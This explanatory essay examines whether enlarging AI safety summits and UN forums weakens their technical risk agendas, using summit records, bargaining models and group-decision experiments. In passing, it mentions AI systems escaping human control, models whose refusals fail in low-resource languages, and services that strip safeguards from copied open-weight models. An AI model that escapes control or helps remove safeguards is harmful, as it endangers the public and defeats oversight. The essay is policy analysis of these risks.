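# Does broadening the membership of AI safety forums dilute or strengthen their technical risk agendas?

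## What the forums are and what would count as dilution

Since 2023, governments have met at a series of summits to discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence (AI). Twenty-eight countries and the European Union attended the first, which the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the fourth, in New Delhi in February 2026, 89 countries and international organisations endorsed the closing declaration, according to DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026). The United Nations opened a separate forum in Geneva in July 2026, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to its *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

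Critics say that safety got less attention as the meetings grew. Before the New Delhi summit, Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the dialogue group AI Safety Connect, told Transformer he worried that "this broadening leads to a dilution of what was started at Bletchley" (*India's AI summit is trying to do too much*). Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, argued in Geneva that AI is too consequential for a few to shape and that "we need a conversation that's global, inclusive, and grounded in evidence" (Xinhua, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*, 2026). Miailhe was complaining about the number of topics, while Gill was talking about the number of countries with a say.

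A forum is a recurring meeting or standing body in which governments, and sometimes companies and experts, deal with a shared problem. Its technical risk agenda is the part of its work that identifies, measures and reduces specific hazards, such as the chance that an AI model helps someone build a biological weapon. Breadth is the number and variety of states that take part. Dilution is a decline in the attention, precision, depth or follow-through the forum gives its technical risk agenda.

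### How forums differ

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways to decide who may join. The host can choose the guests, as the UK did for Bletchley. Members can agree on criteria, such as a country's AI capabilities, its pool of expert talent or its legal authority over the companies that build the most advanced systems. A permanent core can admit further guests chosen by the host. Membership can also be open to every state, as it is at the UN. Velasco and colleagues expect legitimacy to increase as membership approaches universal, but they also expect decisions to become harder, with a risk of "watered-down outcomes". This is policy advice based on the judgement of experienced people, some of whom helped to run the summits, and it still needs testing.

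Forums differ just as much in who sets their agendas. At the AI summits, the host does, and Velasco and colleagues observe that each meeting's main focus has largely followed the host's national priorities. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), a July 2026 update of the earlier memo, still described host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat. A permanent secretariat, an office that prepares meetings and tracks promises between them, can give a forum more continuity. In other forums, the members choose the subjects. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the Geneva dialogue, lists seven themes, including safe and trustworthy systems, gaps in capacity, human rights and open-source software. Two co-chairs, one from a developing and one from a developed country,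 then pick the main topics of each session. Member states had thus agreed on a wide range of subjects before delegations met in Geneva, but excluded military AI.

Forums also differ in their decision rules. Under a consensus rule, a decision passes only if no member formally objects, so every member has a veto. Under a voting rule, a majority can proceed over objections. For summit declarations, each government chooses whether to endorse the text, and a refusal does not stop the others. A chair's summary requires no agreement because the chair writes down what participants discussed. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records a suggestion that developers should have to prove some models safe before deploying them, and another that governments should test models early in training. Precise technical wording in such a document is evidence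 that someone raised an idea, but not that governments accepted it.

The UN dialogue also ends in a co-chairs' summary. For the second session, in 2027, the General Assembly has asked the co-chairs to seek "common understandings" among governments. Negotiators had earlier considered a weightier outcome, a resolution on AI governance, but a July 2025 draft dropped the plan for consultations on it, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*.

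### More states, more kinds of participant, more subjects

A "broader" forum may mean one with more states, one in which companies, campaigners and scientists have joined the states, or one that covers more subjects. The last is a change of scope and can happen without new members, as it did at the 2024 Seoul summit. Velasco and colleagues report that Seoul brought together the same 28 participants as Bletchley. Its hosts added innovation and inclusivity to safety as priorities, as Dennis, Clifford and colleagues note in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*. Bletchley had a precise scope and included countries from every region and income group, according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*. A varied group can therefore hold a narrow discussion, at least for two days and on a subject the host has fixed in advance.

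New states and new kinds of participant may even push an agenda in opposite directions. Before the Geneva session, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This is limited evidence, because people who send in submissions select themselves, and "safety" might mean protecting children to one respondent and runaway AI systems to another. But the split gives some reason to expect that adding scientists would affect an agenda differently from adding governments.

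Attendance is also a poor guide to influence. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) argues that these forums look open to everyone, while states keep the decisive role in setting agendas, negotiating and implementing agreements. New Delhi was the first summit that people could attend without an invitation, and the organisers recorded 600,000 participants. Yet according to *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), civil society groups remained outside the main discussions on the day the heads of the large technology companies attended.

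### Four measures of dilution

The simplest measure of dilution is the share of sessions, working groups or pages that deal with hazards. Safety was the whole subject at Bletchley. Transformer reported that the organisers in New Delhi gave it one working group out of seven. A falling share need not mean less work, though, because Bletchley brought together about 150 people, and one seventh of a very large event could easily involve more.

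A text's wording is precise if it identifies the hazard, the systems that might cause it and the test that would reveal it. "AI should be trustworthy" identifies none of these. Counting words is a rough substitute for close reading, but it can be informative. Anda Bologa notes in CEPA's *AI Summitry* that the New Delhi declaration contains neither "risk" nor "safety". However, a text can use both words often and still commit nobody to anything.

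Depth is how much more an agreement requires of its members than they would have done anyway. It is the hardest of the four to measure because it requires guessing what members would have done without the agreement. Sixteen companies made promises at the Seoul summit. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Samsung and others pledged to attack their own models in search of weaknesses and to publish frameworks for severe risks. The UK government's summary records that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had already published safety policies before Bletchley. Samsung is not on that earlier list, so the pledge probably required more of Samsung than of Anthropic. Bologa ties depth directly to breadth, writing of the New Delhi text that "This breadth is by design." By her count, some 91 countries could endorse the text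 because it creates no hard expectations about testing, disclosure or liability.

Follow-through is what members do afterwards. The companies at Seoul accepted the Paris summit of February 2025 as a deadline, and a civil society project then published a tracker of their commitments. The Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* sets out a plan to track the promises from all four summits. Any such record has to be read together with depth, because a government can keep all its promises if they don't require it to do anything.

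### How a larger membership could strengthen the work

Broader membership most directly helps by extending the forum's coverage. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) observes that companies are apt to look for permissive jurisdictions when rules differ between countries. A new member that hosts developers or data centres therefore closes a gap, but the gain depends on who joins. According to Transformer's article, only the United States and China can develop frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence, and a couple of other countries matter to the supply chain. If that is right, the hundredth member adds almost nothing to the oversight of frontier development, though it may add a good deal where the hazard comes from how people use a system.

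Newcomers may also know of hazards that the first members missed. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, told Transformer that mainstream discussion of AI safety had left out the expertise and circumstances of the global South. Newcomers do not always want laxer rules. In its submission to the UN, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global South Alliance asks governments to define "AI red lines", uses of AI that they would treat as unacceptable because of the danger to human rights and democracy. That would be stricter than anything in the New Delhi declaration as Bologa describes it, but it concerns different harms from those the Bletchley summit focused on.

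A related gain is data that only non-members hold. Tanner and colleagues report that experts at a Brookings Institution forum in July 2026 broadly agreed on the need for more evidence of how AI systems behave once people are using them. Some of that evidence will exist only in the countries where a system fails. The same experts complained that people outside the leading laboratories can see little of the safety practices inside them. Admitting developers might help more with that problem than admitting another state.

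The last argument is that countries may be readier to follow rules they helped to write, and so far most have written none. Chesterman cites a UN estimate from 2024 that only seven states, the members of the G7 group of rich democracies, were party to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while about a hundred were party to none. The ITU, the UN's telecommunication agency, uses this argument to defend the Geneva dialogue, which it says gives "every government an equal seat". China is the most important test. Dennis and colleagues write that Beijing does not accept the G7 or the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, as legitimate places for global governance but considers itself a founding member of the summit series. Yet taking part was evidently not enough to secure China's support, since it signed the Bletchley declaration but stayed out of the one at Seoul, where it had the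 same seat.

### What counts as a technical risk

How much dilution people find depends on what they think the agenda was for. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the Bletchley meeting, says that AI safety has no universally agreed definition but describes it as preventing and mitigating harms from AI. For the summit, the government chose two risks: misuse, for instance by someone planning a biological attack or a cyberattack, and loss of control, in which an advanced system stops acting in line with human intentions. The government left misinformation, bias and mass automation to forums already working on them.

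Some people objected at once. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" that shut existing models out of regulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. The chair's summary records that participants at Bletchley also had differing views on which risks should come first, and that there was a call to tackle current harms with the same energy as those at the frontier. The dispute therefore began before the membership grew.

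Those who want a wider meaning of "technical" have a fair point. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in a language that was scarce in its training data. An engineer can measure that failure by putting the same requests in both languages, and can work to reduce it. It is also a route to catastrophic misuse, so it is hardly a separate, softer subject. Harms already under way, such as sexual deepfakes of women and girls, can also be specific and measurable. Access to computing power, training programmes and investment are not hazards, though they may be more urgent for a poor country than anything discussed at Bletchley.

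A forum that drops biological weapons in favour of language failures has diluted its technical risk agenda only on the narrow reading. If it drops both in favour of investment plans, it has diluted the agenda on either reading. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, raises a practical objection to combining everything. He warns that a summit that tried to cover extreme risks, social harms and economic growth together would confuse separate problems and make progress on none of them.

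### Why the cause is hard to isolate

Even a clear case of dilution would not show that new members caused it, because membership rarely changes alone. For the 2025 Paris summit, France invited about 90 countries, but it also renamed the event an "Action Summit" and shifted its focus towards innovation and investment. A new US administration had also just taken office. Ó hÉigeartaigh recounts a report in *The Times* that the United States had insisted on a closing statement with no reference to existential risk. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed the statement. All three governments had been at Bletchley, so much of the visible pressure came from founding members, whatever the sixty or so additional countries wanted.

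More governments will sign a text that asks little of them, so the long list of endorsements in New Delhi may be a result of shallow wording rather than its cause. The summit host also picks both the guests and the subjects, so its preferences can produce a wide membership and a thin safety agenda without either causing the other.

Four summits, each under a different host or pair of hosts, are too few to separate these explanations. Seoul is the closest to a clean comparison because the guest list stayed the same, yet the scope still widened. A better test would change only the number of parties, which is possible in a formal model of bargaining but not at real summits.

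## What models of bargaining predict about size and depth

Since the 1960s, economists and political scientists have modelled how group size affects agreements, mostly with pollution and trade in mind. They disagree about whether extra members make an agreement weaker. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether every member must follow the same rule and whether a state that stays outside can still benefit.

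### Why large groups do too little

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson made the classic argument that large groups will provide less of a shared good, such as cleaner air, than small ones, unless someone can compel or reward contributions. All members enjoy such a good whether or not they contributed. Each bears the full cost of its own contribution but receives only a share of the benefit, and that share is smaller in a larger group. Olson assumed that members act in their own interest, so they have less reason to contribute as the group grows.

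*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) estimates how far countries acting in their own interest fall short of the efficient effort to cut emissions. In the simplest version of the model, countries differ only in size, and each cuts its emissions until a further cut would cost more than the damage the country itself would avoid. A country with a tenth of world output suffers a tenth of the damage, so it will pay only a tenth of what a cut is worth to the world. Ten equal countries therefore make 10% of the efficient effort. When countries are unequal, the figure is the sum of their squared shares of output. For the real world that is about 12%, the same as for roughly eight equal countries. Most of the almost 200 countries are so small that they hardly affect the sum, so counting delegations exaggerates how hard the problem is.

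A treaty could improve on this, but no world government exists to make countries sign one or keep to it. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models what treaties can achieve under that condition. An agreement is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving. The paper uses one model in which countries decide once and another in which they interact repeatedly and can punish one another. In both, agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource.

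An example with identical countries and the kind of costs that Nordhaus assumes shows why. Each unit of effort by any country is worth 1 to every country, and a country's costs are half the square of its own effort. A country acting alone stops at one unit, because any more would cost it more than it gets back. Members of a coalition also count one another's benefits, so in a coalition of four each contributes four units. Together they produce 16 units at a cost of 8 each, which leaves each with a net benefit of 8. If one leaves, the other three cut back to three units each and the leaver contributes one. The leaver then gets the benefit of ten units at a cost of 0.5, a net benefit of 9.5, so it is better off outside.

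| Members | Effort by each | Net benefit of staying | Net benefit of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 50.0 | 81.5 |

Only coalitions of two or three countries are stable. Nordhaus gets the same result, and in his model it does not depend on the number of countries. Ten countries would split into five pairs and make a fifth of the efficient effort.

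This limit depends on how much the members commit to do, though. The table assumes they do everything that would benefit the coalition as a whole. If each member instead gives the others' benefits only a tenth of the weight it gives its own, a coalition of 21 can survive, with each member contributing three units. That is far below the 21 units per member that would be ideal for a group of that size, but it is three times what each would have contributed anyway, and the same as in the fully committed coalition of three. Total effort among the 21 countries would be 63 units, compared with 27 if three cooperated fully and the other 18 acted alone. The larger coalition is fragile, however, because it relies on every remaining member reducing its contribution by a tenth of a unit when one leaves, and governments are unlikely to respond so precisely.

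Barrett (1999) later showed that no fixed number separates small groups from large ones. Depending on the problem, full cooperation can fail with only three countries or hold with 200. But in his model, a treaty can keep all 200 or so countries in only when they have little to gain from cooperating. The undemanding New Delhi declaration fits that pattern, but it also fits other explanations.

### One rule for everyone

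Members may also weaken an agreement because they disagree about how strict it should be. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, modelled states that vote on one rule for all of them. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates their reasoning with eleven states. The most willing state prefers a strictness of 1, the next prefers 0.9, and so on down to 0. If all eleven join and a simple majority decides, the rule is 0.5, the middle state's preference. If only the five most willing join, the rule is 0.8.

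Adding less willing states lowers what an agreement requires of everyone, which is known as the broader-deeper trade-off. Downs and colleagues concluded that institutions that "start out small will tend to become deeper", and the practical advice is to admit other states only as they become more willing. In the original model, decisions require a two-thirds majority, which would let a little over a third of the members block newcomers from loosening the agreement's requirements.

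A deeper rule for fewer states is not necessarily an improvement. If the rule is a minimum that states may exceed, the eleven-member agreement produces a total strictness of 7.0, while the five-member agreement produces 5.8, including whatever the six outsiders do on their own. But Gilligan points out that a state can refuse to join. A district that loses a vote in a national parliament must still obey the law, but the state that wanted a strictness of 0 would probably not sign a treaty that sets it at 0.5.

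Under a consensus rule, the outcome depends on the least willing state rather than the middle one. Suppose that each state's preferred strictness is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, that preferences are independent, and that consensus binds everyone to the lowest preference. With N states, the expected strictness of the agreement is 1/(N+1), because the N preferences divide the line into N+1 gaps of equal average length and the lowest preference lies at the end of the first gap. For 10 states, the expected strictness is about 0.09.

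A consensus rule can also prevent agreement altogether. If each of N states has an independent 1% chance of objecting to a text, the chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.99^N.

| States | Expected strictness, consensus | Expected strictness, majority | Chance of at least one objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.125 | about 0.5 | 7% |
| 28 | 0.034 | about 0.5 | 25% |
| 88 | 0.011 | about 0.5 | 59% |
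| 194 | 0.005 | about 0.5 | 86% |

The text loses most of its strictness while the group is still small. Going from one state to seven lowers the expected result by 0.375, while going from 28 to 88 lowers it by only 0.023. If this model described the AI summits, the 28 countries at Bletchley would already have produced a nearly empty text, and the newcomers could hardly have weakened it further. There is a 32% chance that the least willing of the 88 was one of the original 28, in which case the other 60 would not weaken it at all. The risk of an objection, however, more than doubles between 28 and 88. On these assumptions, enlarging a group that is already fairly large is more likely to leave it with no text than to make the text noticeably weaker.

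The example probably underestimates how strict the rule would be. A state that prefers a strictness of 0.1 might accept 0.2 if the alternative were no rule. If every state were that flexible, the expected strictness would roughly double, but it would still fall as the group grew.

### Which assumptions produce the effect

Voting by majority, or by any other fixed proportion, removes the effect of size in this example. Under a two-thirds rule, the expected strictness settles near one third, however many states take part. Allowing the group to overrule one objector helps much less. With 28 states it raises the expected result from 0.034 to 0.069, and the result still falls towards zero as more states join. Gilligan's objection that the losers can walk away also applies again under any voting rule.

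Size matters less when states' preferences are correlated. If 88 states belonged to seven blocs, each with one shared preference, the expected result under consensus would be 0.125, the same as for seven separate states and more than three times the result for 28 states with independent preferences. If each bloc also decided as one whether to object, the chance of an objection would drop from 59% to 7%. A forum of many similar states can therefore agree on more than a smaller, more varied one, though size would stop mattering altogether only if all states wanted the same thing.

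Payments between states can in principle remove the effect completely. Suppose a state's loss grows with the square of the distance between the common rule and its own preference. Total losses are then smallest when the rule equals the average preference, which is about 0.5 for a group of any size. The strict states could pay the reluctant ones to accept that rule and still be better off.

Nordhaus doubts that such bargains would last. If three countries share a gain of 300 and any two of them can decide how to divide it, they might begin with 100 each, but two could then take 110 each and leave 80 for the third. The third could win one of them back with a better offer, so no division would be stable. Under consensus the third country could veto the change, but every country could also hold out for a larger payment, which would give reluctant states a further reason to exaggerate their reluctance.

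### Different duties for different members

Gilligan's main objection to the common rule is that many treaties let members take on different duties. The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, gave some countries individual emissions targets. Suppose two states are willing to cut their pollution sharply and a third wants to keep its own high. The third state gains nothing if the other two pollute more, so weakening their duties would not make the treaty more attractive to it.

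In Gilligan's model, five states produce pollution that harms them all. Without a treaty, four of them would emit 1 unit each and the fifth would emit 2. One state proposes a treaty that gives each member its own limit, and all the invited states must accept it. If any refuses, the next proposer is chosen at random and bargaining continues. The treaty must also ensure that no member would gain by cheating and then accepting the punishment, a period in which the others return to their old levels of pollution.

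| | Treaty with all five | Treaty without the fifth state |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer's pollution | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Pollution of each of the next three | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Fifth state's pollution | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| Total | 2.18 | 3.47 |

Three of the four cleaner states do more when the dirtiest state joins. Each of them will accept any treaty that is at least as good for it as further bargaining. The dirtiest state's reduction makes them better off, so the proposer can ask more of them before they would refuse. Gilligan proves that in this model an extra member never weakens the duties of the members other than the proposer, measured as a share of what they would have done anyway. The proposer's own duties may weaken slightly, but not by enough to cancel the gain.

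When Gilligan requires everyone in the model to adopt the same limit, the trade-off returns. The common limit becomes a weighted average of all members' preferences, and sometimes no agreement can include everyone. A currency union is a real example, because its members share one money supply. Before the euro, European governments discussed whether a "hard core" should go ahead without the rest, and they set economic conditions for entry.

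The model's weak point is its requirement that all invited states accept. The fifth state would be better off outside, where it could enjoy the others' reductions without making any of its own. It signs only because refusing would delay the whole treaty. Gilligan acknowledges that this requirement is a limitation, since real treaties usually take effect once a certain number of states have ratified them. Giving states different duties therefore resolves disagreement about strictness but does not prevent the free-riding that concerned Olson and Barrett.

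Gilligan also cites the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the 1947 trade treaty. Its founders invited a wide range of states and soon admitted India, one of the most protectionist countries in the world, which shows that founders do not always worry about dilution. This example is weaker evidence for Gilligan's model because members of a trade treaty can deny its benefits to outsiders, and the model does not cover that situation.

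Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, argue that a single agreement for all states wastes incentives because it offers them the same terms even though compliance burdens some much more than others. Tailoring separate deals avoids that waste but requires much more negotiation. If every pair of states needed its own deal, 28 states would need 378 deals and 88 would need 3,828. A forum with a small secretariat could more realistically sort its members into a few classes, each with its own duties.

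The trade-off between size and depth should apply to AI agreements that set the same terms for every member, such as a summit declaration, a shared definition of a dangerous capability or a common method of testing for one. It need not apply to a treaty that required countries with frontier developers to inspect those developers and asked other countries only to report incidents. A government that hosts no frontier developer would have little reason to demand weaker inspections, unless it hoped to attract one.

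### Whom to invite

Founders must also decide which states to let in. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *Rational Design*, tested several conjectures about this against case studies by other researchers. They expected states to restrict membership when members have strong reasons to cheat, to shut out those who would not cooperate. They also expected restrictions when states are unsure of each other's intentions, because a demanding entry test reveals who is serious about cooperating. They expected wider membership when states mainly disagree over who gains most.

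The conjecture about cheating failed in all three case studies that addressed it. One, by Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach, dealt with problems in which some states cause the harm and others suffer it. If German factories put chemicals in a river that flows to the Netherlands, a treaty without Germany is useless to the Dutch. Koremenos and colleagues add that international institutions rarely expel anyone, so exclusion is a poor punishment in practice. The other two conjectures did better. James Morrow's study of treaties on prisoners of war, for instance, found value in wide membership because joining showed that a state accepted common standards.

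This evidence is thin, because each conjecture has only two or three cases and the contributors chose which conjectures to address. Still, it weakens the idea that a serious agreement must begin by excluding unwilling states. When those states are the source of the danger, their participation matters more than that of willing states.

Koremenos and colleagues also conjectured that an institution covers more subjects as the number of participants grows. A state with little interest in the original subject may want something else in return for its support, as when a poor country asks for technology before it accepts an environmental rule. This would explain why membership and scope often widen together at AI forums, but none of the eight case studies tested the conjecture. Such trades could strengthen a technical risk agenda by bringing in states that would otherwise stay away, but they could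 also crowd it out with other subjects.

### Penalties for staying out

Nordhaus proposes a climate club that deters free-riding by penalising outsiders. Each member promises a minimum price on carbon emissions, and all members charge the same percentage tariff on imports from non-members. Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model of the world economy with 15 regions. Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price tested.

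In the calculation for the United States, if all the other rich countries had joined at a carbon price of $25 a tonne, the country would still be $8.2 billion a year better off staying out. With a 4% tariff on outsiders, it would instead be $44.1 billion a year better off joining. Part of the gain comes from avoiding the tariff, and a larger part from charging it to others.

The club can be both broad and deep, up to a point. With a target carbon price of $25 a tonne, a 3% tariff was enough to capture all the possible gains from cooperation. With a target of $100, even a 10% tariff was not enough to get every region to join. At medium tariffs, a $100 target produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than a $50 target, because so many regions preferred paying the tariff to joining. Size and depth are in tension here too, but the cause runs in the opposite direction, since steeper demands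 reduce membership.

These results assume that outsiders do not retaliate with their own tariffs and that governments first change trade law to allow the penalties. Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. He proposes instead breaking the problem into separate but linked agreements, for example one for each greenhouse gas.

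An AI club would need a benefit that outsiders want and members can withhold. Signing a summit declaration provides no such benefit, because a government that refuses keeps the same access to chips, models and markets. Members might restrict that access, and the threat would be strongest against countries that depend on it. It would be much weaker against the countries whose membership matters most, which are those able to build their own frontier systems.

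### Why the kind of problem matters

In most of the models so far, a shared good is the sum of everyone's efforts. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* distinguishes these total-effort problems from two other kinds. In a best-effort problem, the outcome depends on the most successful contributor. If one country can deflect an asteroid, everybody is safe. In a weakest-link problem, the outcome depends on whoever contributes least. Smallpox remained a threat to every country until the last one had stopped its spread.

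If states' efforts vary randomly between 0 and 1, the expected best effort is 0.97 among 28 states and 0.99 among 88. When the outcome depends on the best effort, a forum therefore gains little from a larger membership, and a small group of capable states can do the work. When it depends on total effort, every additional contributor helps, though large contributors help most. When it depends on the weakest effort, the risk depends on how many states can cause the harm. The expected weakest effort falls from 0.034 among 28 states to 0.011 among 88, but a smaller forum would only hide the risk, because a state with poor safeguards is dangerous whether or not it attends.

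Work on frontier AI falls under more than one of these headings. Finding a reliable test for a dangerous capability is close to a best-effort problem, because once one laboratory or government institute develops a method, others can adopt it. Preventing a disaster at the frontier is a weakest-link problem, since one careless developer could be enough to cause one, but few actors are involved. If only the United States and China can develop such systems, as Transformer reported, then requiring consensus between those two gives an expected strictness of 0.33 in the simple example. Giving 86 other countries a veto over the same rule would reduce that to 0.011 without making any frontier developer safer. Leaving out either the United States or China would be worse still, because the rule would then miss one of the two countries where the danger arises.

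The two might also fail to agree. Barrett treats mutual restraint, in which states agree on what not to do, as a separate problem. A developer that slows down while its rival continues may lose ground, so each needs some assurance that the other will slow down too. That assurance is easier to arrange in a small forum, but small membership alone does not provide it.

Copied and open-weight models create a weakest-link problem that involves many more parties. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with enough computing power can run and alter it. Theft can have the same effect. Before publication or theft, a rule needs to cover only the developers that can train such a model and the states that regulate them. Afterwards, no government can recall the copies. If one country tolerates a service that removes a model's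 safeguards, people elsewhere may be able to use it.

Wide membership is much more useful in a weakest-link problem like this one, but a common rule set by consensus would probably be weak. Gilligan's separate duties would suit the problem better, combined with help for states that lack the staff or money to carry out theirs. Richer states have a selfish reason to provide that help, because their own safety depends on the least prepared country. Training a poor country's regulators to detect misuse of a copied model would then be part of the technical risk agenda, even if a summit programme listed it under capacity-building. Subsidies for that country's AI industry would be part of it only if they bought the country's cooperation on safety.

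## What experiments and surveys show about group size

Experimenters can change the number of people in a group while keeping the task, rules and rewards the same, which nobody can do with a summit. Some have measured how much people contribute to a shared good, and others have recorded what people talk about when they have to decide something together. Most participants were students, so the results are better evidence of how size might affect a forum than of how large the effect would be.

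### Do larger groups contribute less?

Olson's theory is usually taken to mean that people contribute less to a shared good as their group grows. Isaac, Walker and Williams tested this in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (1994), using groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. They ran 87 experiments with 1,908 participants from economics classes at two American universities.

In each of ten rounds, every participant received 50 tokens and divided them between a private account and a group account. A token in the private account paid its owner one cent. In most of the experiments, a token in the group account paid either 0.30 or 0.75 cents to every member, including the giver. Giving a token therefore cost the giver money, but the group earned most when everyone gave everything. At the lower rate, a token was worth a total of 1.2 cents to a group of four and 30 cents to a group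 of 100. A player who cared only about money and reasoned perfectly would give nothing in either group.

At the lower rate, groups of 40 and 100 gave a larger share of their tokens than groups of 4 and 10. At the higher rate, size made no discernible difference. Individual contributions varied a good deal, though. In the last round of two 100-person games, 37% and 39% of participants gave nothing, while between 15% and 20% gave everything.

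Most of the students were playing for extra course credit, over rounds that lasted several days. To check whether these conditions explained the result, Isaac and colleagues repeated the 40-person game three times for cash in a single sitting, and participants gave even more.

One possible reason is that a large group has more to gain from cooperation. The figures below are for the lower rate. The last column shows how many tokens the other members would each have to contribute, on average, for someone who gave one token to break even.

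| Group size | Each person's gain per round if all give everything | Tokens needed from each other member |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $0.10 | 0.78 |
| 10 | $1.00 | 0.26 |
| 40 | $5.50 | 0.06 |
| 100 | $14.50 | 0.02 |

In a large group, someone who gives to encourage others needs only a tiny response from each of them. This only partly explains the data, because the response needed from each person also changes with group size at the higher rate, where contributions did not.

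Large groups lost their advantage when each member's return was very low. In 40-person groups where a token paid each member only 0.03 cents, contributions decayed to about the levels seen in small groups at the 0.30 rate. *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) had already found that larger groups did worse when each member's return fell as the group grew. The lower return, rather than group size itself, seems to reduce contributions.

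Admitting another country to an AI forum does not reduce what existing members gain from their own efforts, because when a developer makes a model safer, other countries benefit whether or not they attend. These experiments therefore give little reason to think that founders would contribute less after an enlargement, but some reason to expect that most newcomers would contribute little. A small country gains very little from its own efforts, as in Nordhaus's model, so its position is closer to that of the players who got back 0.03 cents.

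The players also had nothing to negotiate. Each chose an amount that nobody else could veto, so the results do not show how hard it is to agree on a text by consensus.

Isaac and colleagues also varied how long ten-person groups played. In two experiments with 40 rounds, contributions fell from an average of 57.5% of tokens to 6.8%. In one with 60 rounds, they fell from 51% to 19.2%. Contributions declined more slowly when more rounds remained. Three experiments with experienced players are limited evidence, but they suggest that members do more when they expect to keep meeting. If so, members of a summit series without a permanent secretariat may contribute less, for a reason that has little to do with how many are invited.

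### Why groups discuss what everyone already knows

A forum can lose technical content even when all its members want to cooperate. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good points and eight bad ones (Cruz, 1994, *Modeling the Sharing and Integration of Information in Group Decision Making Discussions*).

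In some groups, every member read all the points about A and B. In others, all four members read A's four bad points and B's four good ones, but each read only two of A's eight good points and two of B's eight bad ones. Each person therefore saw more bad than good points about A and more good than bad points about B. They could discover that A was better only by combining what they knew.

According to a textbook account from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, 84% of groups chose option A when every member had all the facts, but only 18% did when the facts in A's favour were scattered among members. Psychologists call this kind of puzzle a hidden profile, and they call the tendency to dwell on what everyone knew beforehand the shared-information bias.

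Part of the explanation is probability. Suppose each member has a chance x of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to all n members comes up with probability 1 − (1 − x)^n, because it stays out of the discussion only if all of them fail to mention it. If x is 20%, a fact that everyone knows has a 49% chance of coming up in a group of three and a 74% chance in a group of six, while a fact that only one member knows has a 20% chance in either group.

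Each delegation also has less time to speak in a large forum. Suppose each of 28 delegations has a 10% chance of mentioning a given fact it knows. If 88 delegations share the same total time, that chance falls to about 3% for each. A fact they all know still comes up about 95% of the time, but the chance that a fact known to only one delegation comes up drops from 10% to about 3%.

This is a direct way for specialist knowledge to be left out of the discussion. Nearly every delegation at an AI summit knows that AI may affect jobs, but perhaps only one has a government institute that has tested whether a particular model helps with biological weapons. That test result can go unmentioned even if no one is hostile to the subject. New members can also reverse the effect if they bring people who know about the result. If four of the 88 delegations know about it, the chance that it comes up is about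 12%, slightly higher than with one informed delegation among 28.

In *Information sampling in structured and unstructured discussions of three- and six-person groups*, Stasser, Taylor and Hanna (1989) recorded what groups said. On average, the groups mentioned 46% of the facts that all members knew and 18% of those that only one member knew. The gap was wider in groups of six than in groups of three, as the formula predicts.

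Later studies found similar results. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of hidden profiles. Groups facing one were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the same information, according to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. According to the same article, larger groups (eight people rather than three, for example) typically talked for longer and covered more of the shared information, but did not necessarily bring out more of the information that only one member had, or make better decisions. Cruz found that groups of four made more accurate decisions than groups of eight when members had only 38% of the facts in common. Cruz's result comes from a single doctoral thesis, and findings from groups of up to eight people may not hold for 88 governments.

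*Information Sharing and Team Performance*, a larger review by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, covered 72 studies and almost 4,800 groups. Teams that shared more information performed better, with a correlation of 0.42 overall and 0.50 for information that had not been common knowledge. The review also measured the bias towards common information, on a scale where zero would mean equal attention to common and unique information. The bias was 0.62 for tasks with a demonstrably correct answer and 0.86 for matters of judgement, though only four studies were of the second type. Much of what an AI summit discusses is a matter of judgement, such as whether biological weapons or job losses should come first.

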